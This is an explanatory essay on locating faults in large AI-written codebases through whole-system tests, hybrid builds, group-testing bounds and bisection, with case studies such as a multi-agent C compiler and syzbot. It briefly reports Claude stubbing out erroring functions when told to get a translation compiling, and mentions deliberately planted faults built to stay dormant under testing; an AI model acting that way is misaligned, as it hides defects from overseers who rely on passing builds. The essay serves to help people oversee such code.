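# Finding the faulty part of a large AI-generated artifact from whole-system tests

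## The problem and its vocabulary

Suppose AI agents have written a software system of 1,000 files. The overseer, the person responsible for the system, knows only that it fails when run as a whole, and the failure doesn't show which file is faulty. *Fault localization* is the job of working out which part of a system makes it misbehave. Engineers usually do this by reading the code or stepping through it as it runs. Another family of methods doesn't require reading the code. The overseer runs the system many times, each time replacing a different selection of the suspect files with trusted ones, and infers from the passes and failures which file is faulty. Programmers have used such methods on human-written code for decades.

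That matters more now because agents write so much. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, developers propose a change to a project as a *pull request*, which normally waits for review before being merged. According to *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on its own activity, more than 40 percent of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17 percent in March. Rojas put the September total at 110 million agent-drafted pull requests in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). This is a count of proposals, not lines of code, and the true number may be higher because GitHub can count only the agents it detects.

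The share is higher at Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026 and each engineer contributed over 45 times the daily volume of 2024, according to the stock-market prospectus that Montoro covered in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The prospectus doesn't define "contribution", so the 45-fold figure deserves some caution. But people read no faster than they did two years ago, so even a much smaller increase would produce more code than they could review, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* identifies human review as the likely bottleneck. Anthropic also checked its past incidents and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them, while the rest would still have surfaced as failures of a running service.

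### Parts, tests and a version to trust

The *artifact* is the whole output being examined. Here it is a codebase, but it could also be a series of patches or the record of what an agent did over several hours. The overseer divides it into *parts*, the units that a search can include or leave out. Files are convenient because build tools already handle them one by one, but functions, commits (saved sets of changes) and the steps of an agent's run also work. The search can only narrow the fault down to a part, so if the parts are files, someone must still find the bad line within the file.

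A *fault* is a defect in one part that can make the whole artifact fail, sometimes only when combined with a defect elsewhere. An *end-to-end test* runs the whole artifact and returns only pass or fail. Tests of single functions would narrow the search for a fault much faster, but they exist only where somebody wrote them, and parts that pass their own tests can still fail together.

The search also needs replacements for the parts it leaves out. These come from a *reference version*, which is a trusted implementation or earlier state. It could be last week's working release, or an established program such as GCC, which served as the reference when Claude agents wrote a C compiler. A *hybrid* is a build that takes some parts from the suspect version and the rest from the reference version.

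Anthropic describes a small search like this. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it isolated a single debugging flag that triggered the crash. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. In this case, the parts were the settings and the test was whether a job crashed. Testing parts one at a time is practical when there are few parts or the tests are quick. With 1,000 files and a test that takes an hour, it can take six weeks.

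### The failure function

Number the parts from 1 to n, and let S be any set of them. The hybrid for S takes the parts in S from the suspect version and the rest from the reference version. The *failure function* f(S) is 1 if this hybrid fails the test and 0 if it passes. It contains all the information that testing hybrids can give about where the fault is.

The overseer starts with two of its values. With every part suspect, f is 1, since the whole system fails. With no part suspect, f is 0, since the reference version passes. (If the reference version fails too, then either the test is wrong or both versions share the fault, and swapping parts between them will not locate it.)

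The shape of f depends on the kind of fault:

- If file 417 alone is at fault, f(S) = 1 exactly when S contains file 417.
- *Independent faults* each make the whole fail by themselves. If files 12, 417 and 803 are all broken in this way, f(S) = 1 when S contains at least one of them.
- *Interacting faults* have an effect that depends on which other parts are present. Say that the new file 12 no longer rejects empty lists and the new file 417 has begun to send them. Either file works with the old version of the other, and f(S) = 1 only when S contains both.

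*Multi-level analysis of compiler induced variability and performance tradeoffs* (Bentley, Briggs and colleagues, 2018) presents FLiT, a tool built on this model. FLiT is for scientific software whose results change with the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. In Laghos, a gas simulation, a more aggressive optimization setting made the first iteration 2.42 times as fast, but it also shifted the computed energy by 11.2 percent and made the gas density negative, which is physically impossible. FLiT uses the same source code compiled under trusted settings as a reference, links compiled files from the trusted and suspect versions into hybrids, and compares each hybrid's output with the reference output. It traced the Laghos problem to one function in 14 runs.

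The team then planted 4,376 small arithmetic perturbations in another program, LULESH. Every time, FLiT either found the right function or correctly reported that the perturbation had no effect, using an average of 15 runs. Its reference version was unusually good because it came from the same source as the version being tested, and every file had an exact counterpart.

### What a search has to assume

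Fifteen runs are enough only because f behaves well. Five assumptions recur across the search methods, though few methods need all of them.

1. The failure is reproducible: the same hybrid gives the same result every time. FLiT requires this, and for programs that vary from run to run Bentley and colleagues suggest recording an execution and playing it back. AI agents break the assumption routinely. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that a test of an agent may pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the agent. A test that does both on the same version is a *flaky test*.

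2. The overseer can test any subset, so that all 2^n hybrids build and run. Real code resists this. If two files changed their shared interface together, a hybrid with only one of them may not compile, and the result is an *unresolved test*, one that gives no usable answer. Even FLiT had to force every compiler onto a single implementation of the C++ standard library before it could rely on linking the pieces.

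3. The failure is *monotone*: it never disappears when more suspect parts come in. Formally, if f(S) = 1 and T contains S, then f(T) = 1. A pair of errors that cancel is enough to break this. If one new file doubles a price and another halves it, each fails alone and the two together pass.

4. One part suffices: every failing hybrid contains a part that would cause the failure alone. Bentley and colleagues call this the assumption of "singleton blame sites" and say that it holds frequently in practice. Without it, they note, a search would have to consider all possible subsets of files or functions, "an exponential problem".

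5. The tests do not lie: "fail" means that the fault under investigation is present and active, and "pass" means that it is not. A test can be perfectly reproducible and still wrong in the same way every time. For agents, Huo and colleagues stress how hard it is to define a correct result at all, because the same request can have several acceptable answers. Hybrids add a trap of their own, since an old part and a new part may clash and produce a failure that has nothing to do with the original one. A bare "fail" looks the same in both cases.

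If the failure is monotone and one faulty part is enough to cause it, f is a logical OR, so the hybrid fails exactly when it contains at least one faulty part. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) describes the same function for a pool of items, which tests positive if at least one item in it is defective. The original items were blood samples from American soldiers in the 1940s, which army doctors could mix and test for syphilis together.

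### The fewest tests that can work

There is a floor under the number of tests, and it follows from counting alone. Each test has two possible results, so T tests have at most 2^T possible sequences of results. If two explanations of the failure would produce the same sequence, the overseer has no way to tell them apart. To separate M explanations, 2^T must therefore be at least M, which gives

T ≥ log₂ M.

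A test returns at most one bit of information, and the overseer needs log₂ M bits. Aldridge and colleagues call this the *counting bound*. It applies to both *adaptive* searches, in which each test may depend on earlier results, and *non-adaptive* ones, in which the overseer fixes all the tests in advance.

When exactly k of n parts are involved, M is the number of ways to choose k things from n, n!/(k!(n−k)!). For the system of 1,000 files:

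| What the overseer knows beforehand | Possible explanations | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| One file is at fault | 1,000 | 10 |
| One pair of files interacts | 499,500 | 19 |
| Exactly five independent faults | about 8.25 trillion | 43 |
| Independent faults, any number of them | 2^1000 − 1 | 1,000 |

Going from one fault to five multiplies the number of possible explanations by about eight billion, but the number of tests needed by only a little over four. That is why searching by test can work on artifacts far too large to read. The savings depend on faults being rare. If any number of files might be bad, as in the last row, the overseer needs at least 1,000 tests and may as well test each file alone.

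Accepting some chance of a wrong answer does not reduce the minimum number of tests much. According to Aldridge and colleagues, if all M possible explanations are equally likely, the chance of naming the right one after T tests is at most 2^T/M. Nine tests therefore give at most a 51 percent chance of finding a single fault among 1,000 files, and 40 tests give at most a 13 percent chance of finding all five when there are five faults. Information from outside the tests helps more. If an error message narrows a single fault to 50 of the files, the minimum falls from ten tests to six.

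A search often needs more tests than the minimum, because a test yields a full bit only when pass and fail are equally likely beforehand. With one fault among 1,000 files, that means a hybrid with half of the files suspect. For an interacting pair, the hybrid should have about 707 suspect files, since both members must be present for the failure to appear. For five independent faults, it should have only about 129. With 500 suspect files and five such faults, the hybrid fails 97 percent of the time, and the overseer learns only about a fifth of a bit. In a small example from Bentley and colleagues, with three faulty items among ten, the bound is 7 tests, testing every item separately takes 10, and their search took 13. Their search saves tests on large sets with few faults.

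### Searching with no assumptions

Now suppose f can be any function. It can take either value independently on each of the 2^n sets of parts, so there are 2^(2^n) possible failure functions. The overseer already has two of the results, so by the counting bound, identifying f takes 2^n − 2 more tests.

The overseer could ask for less than the whole of f. It would be enough to find a *minimal failing set*, meaning a set of parts that causes the failure while no smaller subset of it does. In the worst case, this takes just as many tests. Suppose every hybrid tested so far has passed and only the complete system fails. The failure may need all n parts, or some smaller set of any size may also cause it. If no rule connects one value of f to another, the overseer can't infer one set's result from the others, and can rule out a smaller failing set only by testing all 2^n − 2 sets between the empty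 one and the full one. For 30 parts that is about a billion tests, which would take some 2,000 years at a minute each. For 1,000 parts, the number of tests has 302 digits.

If we assume only that failures are monotone, n tests are enough instead of 2^n − 2. Suppose the whole fails and each of the n hybrids that lack just one suspect part passes. Every smaller set must then pass too, because any larger hybrid containing a failing set would also fail. This shortcut is valid only if the assumption holds, and proving that a failure is monotone would itself take an exponential number of tests. A method can still look for signs at the end that the assumption is false. FLiT tests the set of parts it has found and stops with an error if the result differs from that of the full suspect set.

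All of these searches start from a failed test. If no test triggers the fault, the whole artifact and every hybrid pass, so the results cannot distinguish the bad file from the other 999. Repeating the same test does not help. The overseer needs a new test whose input triggers the fault, but someone who plants a fault on purpose can design it to stay dormant on any input that an overseer is likely to try.

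## Building versions that contain only some of the suspect parts

Running an end-to-end test on a hybrid narrows the search, because only the suspect parts in the hybrid can cause a failure. Suppose the overseer builds a hybrid by putting 100 of the 1,000 suspect files into the reference version. If the hybrid passes, that one run shows that none of the 100 files breaks the system by itself. If it fails, at least one of them is involved.

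The overseer can also start from the failing system and replace suspect files with trusted ones. This tests whether the suspect files are necessary for the failure, while adding them to a working reference version tests whether they are sufficient to cause it. The two approaches give the same answer when only one file is faulty, but not when five files have independent faults. Adding any one of the five to the reference version breaks it, while replacing one in the failing system leaves the other four, so the system still fails. Adding therefore works better when there are several faults, but it needs a trusted counterpart for every file, whereas replacing needs one only for each file being replaced.

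### Four ways to neutralise a part

Neutralising a part means replacing it with something that lacks the fault and lets the rest of the system run. The cleanest way is to take the counterpart from a reference version. LLVM, a project that develops compilers, publishes a script called abtest.py that does this. The user supplies one folder of compiled files from before the failure began, another from after, and a command that links a list of files and tests the result. The script first checks that the old files together pass and the new ones together fail, and stops otherwise. It skips files identical in both folders, since they can't cause a difference in the result, and warns about files that have no counterpart. Once it has found a bad file, the user can run it again on the functions inside that file.

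If there is no separate reference version, an earlier version of the artifact may serve instead. Reverting a file to last week's state is easy, and the old file usually fits because most of the system once worked with it. But later work may rely on the change being reverted. If the overseer reverts a commit that added a column to a database, every later commit that reads the column breaks. Reverting a file that didn't exist last week means deleting it.

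A third option is to replace a part with a *stub*, a dummy that does nothing or returns a fixed value. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes two unintended examples. In May 2026, Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Told to get the code to compile, Claude at one point stubbed out the functions that had errors. Elsewhere, the translation put a necessary function call inside a debugging check that Rust leaves out of release builds. Debug builds worked, but in release builds the development server's live reloading broke in some projects, even though the function itself was fine. A deliberate stub can mislead in the same way, because the system may fail because the part is missing. Stubs are safest for parts the system can do without, such as logging or a cache.

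The fourth way is to have another model rewrite the part, which has become affordable. Sumner puts the cost of translating Bun's 1,448 Zig files at about $165,000, or $114 for an average file of 370 lines, including review and repairs. At that rate, an overseer who has narrowed the fault to a dozen files could replace them for under $1,400, while rewriting all 1,000 files in the running example would cost about $114,000. The rewriting model needs a description of what the file should do, because it may reproduce the fault if it works from the faulty file alone.

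### Sixteen agents and one kernel

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project that got stuck until it used hybrids. In early 2026 Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler in Rust from scratch, without internet access. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, and merged its changes when it finished. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The finished compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor.

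At first the agents could easily divide the work, because the compiler test suites contained hundreds of separate tests and each agent could pick a different failing one. When the pass rate reached 99 percent, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis. They then moved on to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which Carlini calls "one giant task" to compile. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have.

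Carlini's solution was to use GCC, which already compiles Linux correctly, as the reference. A test harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it broke, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again. This let agents with different random sets of files work on different bugs at the same time.

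The parts in this search were the kernel's source files, but the faults were in the compiler. A bad result for one file gave an agent a small input that the compiler mishandled, but the agent still had to find the responsible compiler code. As in FLiT, every compiled file had an exact counterpart.

It matters that GCC compiled *most* of the files. Suppose that Claude's compiler mishandles 40 of them, each badly enough to break the kernel. If Claude's compiler handles a random half of the files, the hybrid will contain about 20 bad ones and almost always fail. If it handles a random one in 40, the hybrid will contain no bad file 36 percent of the time and exactly one 37 percent of the time. When two agents' hybrids each contain exactly one bad file, it will be the same file only one time in 40. As the agents fix bugs, Claude's compiler can handle a larger share of the files.

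However, when Claude's share is as small as one file in 40, a given pair of files lands in it only about once in 1,600 runs, so bugs that need two files rarely show up while the agents are fixing the others. Even after the harness had been used, Carlini found that some pairs of files failed together but worked independently. Finding them required *delta debugging*, a procedure that shrinks a failing set step by step.

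Carlini doesn't explain what was wrong with the pairs, but one possible cause is the way functions pass small numbers to each other. The number travels in a slot larger than it needs, so either the sender or the receiver has to clear the unused space. Suppose GCC's code clears it both when sending and when receiving, while code from Claude's compiler does neither. The leftover data then causes errors only when both files come from Claude's compiler, because in a mixed pair GCC's code clears it.

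LLVM's script could not find a pair like this. It clears a group of files whenever the reference version passes with that group in place, and splits the groups that fail. Eventually it tests the two files separately and clears both. If nothing else is wrong, it ends with the message "Could not identify failing parts". A comment in the code suggests that the test may not be deterministic. That is possible, but an interacting pair also produces this message, and does so every time.

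The experiment also didn't test all of the compiler's work. To start on ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that piece. A hybrid can't test the suspect version of a part that always comes from the reference version.

The harness was also Carlini's idea, not the agents'. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* objected that a human engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and find a workaround when all 16 agents got stuck. That objection seems fair, because the agents could fix a bug once they had a file that triggered it but did not come up with a way to separate the bugs.

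### Two rewrites that had an old version

Sumner describes no builds that mix Bun's old Zig code with its new Rust code, though Bun looks well suited to such hybrids. It had a working old version of 535,496 lines and a test suite with more than a million assertions, written in TypeScript so that it could run against either version. Sumner ported everything at once because an incremental rewrite needs temporary code to join the old and new parts. The two versions were also divided differently, since the Zig code compiled as a single unit and the Rust code as about 100.

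The team located faults by other means. The first full compilation produced about 16,000 errors, which the workflow sorted by file and divided among 64 Claude agents. Crashes came next, each with a *stack trace*, a list of the functions that were running when the program stopped. The agents then worked through failing test files, reducing their number from 972 to 23 in two days. Two more agents reviewed each change for reasons it might be wrong. All of these signals point to a place in the code, so the team had much less need to search with hybrids than it would with a single kernel that won't start.

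The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Sumner explains what caused four of them, but not how the team traced each one to its source.

*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent to 800,000 lines of Rust. The team worked incrementally, porting one component per pull request and shipping 135 releases during the migration, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports 128 pull requests in about 14.5 weeks and mentions N-API, an interface through which JavaScript programs call compiled code. Old TypeScript and new Rust could therefore run in the same program, so the releases during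 the migration contained both.

This makes faults easier to find, because if one release works and the next one fails, the suspects are whatever changed between them. Here that was on average about one ported component plus any ordinary changes. The drawback is that hybrids need the connecting code that Sumner wanted to avoid, which can have faults of its own. According to InfoQ, the team also used automated testing and human review.

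A smaller port shows how an old version can help without being mixed with the new one. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to translate about 25,000 lines of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust in two weeks. The developer required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output and compared them at two stages: the syntax tree the parser builds and the bytecode the compiler generates from it. If the trees match but the bytecode differs, the fault must lie between those stages. This locates the fault in a single run, but only if the overseer can inspect the intermediate results and they have only one acceptable form.

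### Hybrids that fail for their own reasons

A hybrid that does not compile, or that crashes before it reaches the behaviour under investigation, leaves the test unresolved. Counting that result as a failure can make a healthy part look faulty. LLVM's script counts it as a failure because it records only whether the user's command succeeded, and that command both links and tests the files. Suppose that the new file 12 calls a function that exists only in the new file 417, and neither file is faulty. A hybrid in which file 12 is the only new file won't link, so the script lists file 12 among the failing parts. An overseer who writes such a tool should record the build and test results separately and draw no conclusion about the fault from a failed build.

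Unresolved tests can soon outnumber the useful ones. Suppose that the agents changed ten interfaces, each shared by a different pair of files, and that a hybrid builds only if both files in every pair come from the same version. If a random half of the files come from the suspect version, each pair has an even chance of being split, and only one hybrid in 1,024 builds. If a random tenth do, about 14 percent of hybrids build. The overseer can avoid this problem by treating each pair as a single part. No pair is then split, but the search can no longer isolate a fault to one file in a pair.

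Hybrids that build but then fail because of the mixing itself cause worse trouble. A compiler checks that two source files agree on the names and types of the functions they share, but not on the order of day and month in a date or on which of them closes an open file. Engineer's Codex observes that agents doing a rewrite tend to miss this kind of hidden behaviour in the old system. Mixing old and new parts exposes such disagreements, including ones that did no harm while all the parts came from the same version.

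Two more tests help to tell a clash from the original fault. In the first, the overseer puts only the suspected file into the reference version. In the second, the overseer takes only that file out of the failing version. If the file is solely responsible for the fault, the first hybrid fails and the second passes. If it merely clashes with the old parts, the first hybrid also fails, but the second normally still has the original failure. The check is weaker when there are several independent faults, because the second hybrid then fails whether or not the file is faulty. In that case, it helps to compare error messages to see whether the hybrid fails in the same way as the original.

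### Replacements that share the fault

A replacement is only useful if it lacks the fault. Sumner reports a case in which the old and new code shared a fault. Bun's Zig code had an off-by-one error at the end of a list of filenames, but the list had room for 8.4 million names. The translation copied the error and also left a placeholder of 64 where the original used 2,048, which cut the capacity to 270,272 names. Real projects reached that limit, and the program crashed. Swapping the old component back in would have stopped the crash and correctly led the overseer to that component. But comparing the two versions would then have revealed only the wrong placeholder, because both had the off-by-one error.

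Separately written programs can share faults too. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than would be expected if the versions failed independently, and eight versions failed on two of those inputs. The students had found the same cases difficult.

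Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same developer, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The 60 percent figure may not carry over to code, because picking a wrong option is different from writing a faulty function. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that the errors in a second model's rewrite are independent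 of the first model's errors.

The same doubt applies to the compiler project. Another commenter quoted by InfoQ complained that the agents had trained on the code they were supposed to reproduce. If Claude's compiler had picked up an error from GCC, both would compile the affected file wrongly, and compiling some files with one and the rest with the other would not reveal which file it was.

A complete reference version can first be tested by itself, which exposes any shared fault that the test triggers. This check isn't available when a model rewrites only some of the suspect files. Suppose one file among many is faulty, a model rewrites a random half of them, and the system still fails. If the rewrites were certain to be sound, the fault would have to be in the other half. But if a rewrite of the faulty file has probability c of repeating the fault, the probability that the faulty file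 is in the rewritten half is c/(1 + c). For c = 0.3 that is 23 percent, which is too high to rule those files out. A pass is more informative, since it suggests that the rewriting removed or at least masked the fault.

### Artifacts that resist mixing

Compilers are the easy case because their output comes in files that fit together by design. The chapters of a long report are harder to swap. Suppose that an agent writes a 200-page report whose conclusion is wrong, and the overseer replaces chapter 4 with a chapter from another report on the subject. Chapter 5 now refers to figures that no longer exist, and a term may mean different things in the two reports. There is also no automatic test of whether the conclusion is right, so somebody would have to read each hybrid, and ten hybrids take far longer to read than the original report. Swapping parts works better on the calculations behind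 the report, because the overseer can replace one input or formula and run them again.

A plan that can be tried only once is harder still. If a company merger follows an agent's plan and fails, the overseer learns only the value of the failure function for the full set of parts. Nobody can repeat the merger with the old staffing plan and the new budget, or find out whether the reference plan would have worked. The overseer can test as many hybrids as they like in a simulation, but the results are only as good as the simulation's model of the merger.

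Some software comes close to this. For example, a program that converts a company's customer database changes the data, so the second hybrid would start from a different state than the first. The overseer can restore the starting state only from a copy of the database made before the first run.

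## Bisection: finding the change that broke the whole

If the artifact once worked, its commit history already contains hybrids of the working and broken versions, so nobody has to write code to join the two. For example, if there have been 1,000 commits since the last working version, version 400 contains the first 400 and none of the later ones. *Bisection* is a binary search through these versions for the *culprit*, the first version that contains the fault.

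The overseer first checks that version 0 passes the test and version 1,000 fails it, then tests version 500. The faulty commit is among the first 500 if version 500 fails, and among the last 500 if it passes. The overseer then tests the middle of the remaining half and continues until a failing version comes directly after a passing one. The commit between those two versions caused the failure. Since each test halves the candidates, 1,000 commits take at most 10 tests and a million take at most 20. If the history has no branches, no method can guarantee an answer in fewer tests.

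Bisection assumes that the fault enters once and persists, so that every version before the culprit passes and every version from the culprit onwards fails. This is a much weaker assumption than a monotone failure function, because it concerns only 1,001 versions in a fixed order rather than all 2^1000 subsets of the commits. Bisection also needs an earlier version that passes. Carlini's agents couldn't have bisected their kernel failure, because no earlier version of their compiler had produced a working kernel.

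### From punched cards to Git

The earliest published example of bisection that Russ Cox, a developer of the programming language Go, could find comes from a 1983 magazine column, according to research!rsc's *Hash-Based Bisect Debugging in Compilers and Runtimes* (2024). Roy Weil had about a thousand punched cards, one of them bad. The only way to find it was to run some of the cards through a program for several minutes and look for a wildly wrong answer. Weil's predecessors had tried a few cards at a time, but he kept halving the deck and found the bad card in ten runs.

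Weil used bisection to search data. In March 1996 Larry McVoy added a note to the Linux documentation explaining how to search kernel releases the same way, for readers who "know nothing about kernel hacking". The following year Brian Ness and Viet Ngo described an automated system that Cray Research used to release compilers much more often without regressions. When Linus Torvalds created the version control system Git in 2005, he included a command that finds the halfway commit between a good version and a bad one. That command later became *git bisect*, which can run the whole search unattended.

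Cox used git bisect when an update to a newer version of Go made a test fail. At each version, git bisect ran a short script that built Go and ran the test five times, because the failure was intermittent. If the build failed, the script returned exit code 125, which makes git skip that version. If the version of Go was too old for the test program, the script reported a pass without running the test. Someone has to decide in advance how to handle such cases, and a wrong decision sends the search into the wrong half of the remaining versions.

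The log on research!rsc shows 1,360 commits left after the first test, so the search began with about 2,700. Each later test roughly halved the number left. After 12 tests, six counted as passes and six as failures, git identified a change Cox had made to Go's timers. Cox had expected trouble from this change and had included a setting that restored the old timers. The test passed with the old timers restored, which confirmed that the change caused the failure. Another tool then narrowed the failure to one chain of function calls that reached the new code.

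### Histories that branch

When agents work in parallel, the commit history branches. Two agents may start from the same version, make several commits each and then merge their work in a commit with two parents. The *ancestors* of a commit are all the commits it builds on, directly or indirectly, and by convention the commit itself. The culprit is an ancestor of every commit that fails the test and of no commit that passes.

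To decide which commit to test next, git bisect gives each one a score. With n candidates left, of which a(x) are ancestors of commit x,

score(x) = min(a(x), n − a(x)).

Git scores each commit by the number of candidates that testing it would eliminate in the worse of the two outcomes. It then tests the commit with the highest score.

Couder (2009), in *Fighting regressions with git bisect*, works through a small case. One branch has the commits A, B and C, and another has D and E. Commit F merges them, G and H follow, and H fails. C has three ancestors among the eight candidates, counting itself, so its score is 3. No other commit scores above 2, so git tests C first. If C fails, git drops D and E without testing them. Couder notes that they may be bad too, but they can't be the *first* bad commit if there is only one. The search would therefore miss a separate fault in the second branch.

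Courtiel, Dorbec and Lecoq (2023), in *Theoretical analysis of git bisect*, compared this rule with the best possible strategy, the one that needs the fewest tests in the worst case. Finding the best strategy is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast way to find it for every history. Some histories are slow to search under any strategy. If a merge of 500 one-commit branches fails, each passing test of a branch clears only that branch, so the overseer may need all 500 tests.

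In other histories, the problem is git's rule, which favors an even split even when one of the halves is hard to split again. For any k above 2, Courtiel and colleagues construct a history that the best strategy can search in k tests but that may take git bisect 2^(k−1) − 1. With k = 10, the history has 1,022 commits. Half of them form a single merge of 510 branches. The other half form a chain, and each commit in the chain brings in one more commit from the first half. Testing along the chain halves the candidates every time, so ten tests are enough. But the big merge has exactly 511 ancestors, half of the total, so git tests it first. If it fails, git rules out the chain and must test the 510 branches one at a time, for a total of up to 511 tests.

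Developers rarely merge many branches at once, although the Linux kernel contains one merge of 66. If every merge joins only two branches, some commit has between about a third and two thirds of the candidates as ancestors. You can find it by walking back from the last commit, always to the parent with more ancestors. Each step at most roughly halves the number of ancestors, so the walk can't jump from above two thirds to below one third. Each test can therefore eliminate at least about a third of the candidates, and git bisect needs at most log₂ n / log₂ 1.5 tests, or about 1.71 times log₂ n. For 1,000 commits that is about 17 tests, compared with 10 if every test halved the candidates.

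The same paper proposes *golden bisect*, which sometimes accepts a less even split in return for a better one at the next test. It lowers the factor to about 1.44, or 15 tests for 1,000 commits. But in one history of 49 commits, it needs one more test than git bisect.

### Faults that come back, and versions that do not build

A few extra tests are worth running to avoid a wrong answer. Suppose that commit 200 introduces a fault, a later commit fixes it, and commit 800 brings it back. If the fix is commit 500, version 500 passes, and the search moves to the later half and finds commit 800. If the fix is commit 501, version 500 fails, and the search ends at commit 200. The test result changes from pass to fail at both commits, but only commit 800 explains why the system fails today. Removing the named commit from the latest version, as Cox did with the timer setting, would expose the mistake.

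If a range contains several independent faults, bisection finds them one at a time, oldest first. Suppose commits 300 and 700 each break the system. Every version from 300 onwards fails, so the search finds commit 300. After the overseer repairs it, the latest version still fails, so a second search is needed. In that search, the overseer has to apply the repair to every version tested from 300 onwards, or the search will find commit 300 again. If two commits break the system only in combination, the search finds just the later one.

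Git skips versions that don't build and tries a neighbouring one. If the culprit is in a run of such versions, Git can only list the candidate commits and report that the first bad one "could be any of" them. Rewrites by agents can leave long runs of versions that don't build. A bisection of Bun's Rust translation, for example, could not have tested any version saved before the agents had fixed the compilation errors.

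### Syzbot's record on the Linux kernel

The best evidence on how often automatic bisection is right comes from syzbot, a Google system that has tested the Linux kernel with random sequences of system calls since 2017. When the kernel crashes, syzbot tries to produce a small program that reproduces the crash. It runs this program on older and older releases until it finds one that doesn't crash, then uses git bisect between that release and the next.

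Vyukov (2019), in *syzbot bisection analysis*, checked the first 118 results by hand, two weeks after the bisection feature went live. Slightly more than half were correct, and one of the wrong results identified a commit that had changed only a comment. The accuracy rate was above 70 percent for recently introduced bugs and 95 percent for bugs introduced since version 5.0, then the newest kernel. Vyukov hoped future results would match the 95 percent rate. Unrelated bugs contributed to 66 percent of the wrong results, and bugs that were hard to reproduce contributed to 46 percent. Some wrong results involved both.

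Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Industry-Level Cause Bisection Works in Real-World*, compared syzbot's bisection results for 1,070 bugs with the commits that kernel developers later named as the cause. Syzbot was right for 34 percent of the bugs, wrong for 41 percent, and produced no result for 25 percent, so fewer than half of its results were right.

Part of the explanation is that binary search never revisits a decision. After one wrong result, the culprit is outside the range and every later test is wasted. Syzbot tested about 21 kernels per bug on average. If each result had a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, all 21 would be right only about a third of the time. Repeating tests, or using a search that allows for errors, can help.

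Gu and colleagues also traced each failed search to its first error. In half of the failures, the kernel contained the bug but syzbot failed to trigger it. In another 30 percent, a kernel without the bug crashed for some other reason, and syzbot treated any crash as the target bug. Kernels that didn't build or boot mostly slowed the search. Searches that took longer than average tested about 30 commits, where a clean binary search would have needed 14.

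Correct bisection helps a bug report reach the person who will fix the bug. When syzbot's bisection was correct, 70 percent of its messages reached the developer who eventually fixed the bug. For the same bugs, the crash report alone would have reached that developer in 40 percent of cases. When the bisection was wrong, 25 percent of syzbot's messages reached the developer who fixed the bug.

The most recent measurement is in *Meerkat*, by Bursey, Sendner and colleagues. They drew 200 bugs that syzbot had found since 2022 and kept the 150 that at least one of their tools could reproduce. Syzbot's method found the right commit for 35 percent of these, while their tool, Meerkat, found it for 58 percent with about the same median running time.

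Comparing each crash with the original and ignoring unrelated ones raised the number of correct answers only from 53 to 55 by itself. An unrelated crash usually stops the kernel before the bug under investigation can appear, so a search that ignores it records a pass and stops too early, whereas the old search would have gone too far. Most of the improvement came from changing the test program to suit older kernels. One such program triggered its bug by making the 20th memory allocation fail. Kernels before a certain commit also had the bug, but they made one more allocation, so the program had to make the 21st fail instead. Because the unchanged program didn't crash those kernels, Syzbot wrongly identified that commit as the source of the bug, when it had only removed an allocation.

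Meerkat still missed 63 bugs. In 29 cases, the code had changed so much that the test no longer reached the bug, or the kernel's own check for the bug didn't exist yet. Several searches ended at the commit that added the check. Another 19 searches ran into other bugs or general instability, and most of the rest involved kernels that wouldn't boot or intermittent bugs. Bursey and colleagues argue that Meerkat is close to the practical limit for this kind of search. They also found that developers had named the wrong commit for 13 of the original 200 bugs, in some cases probably because syzbot had misled them. The accuracy figures for syzbot therefore contain some error.

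The kernel is hard to bisect because many of its bugs depend on the timing of parallel operations, and a search can cover tens of thousands of commits. A failure that appears on every run and was introduced last week should be much easier to bisect.

### Reading each version instead of running it

A language model can judge an old version without building it. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) describes an agent that does this, working back from the commit that fixed a bug to the one that introduced it. The standard method, from 2005, looks up which commits last changed the lines that the fix deleted, so it doesn't work when a fix only adds lines.

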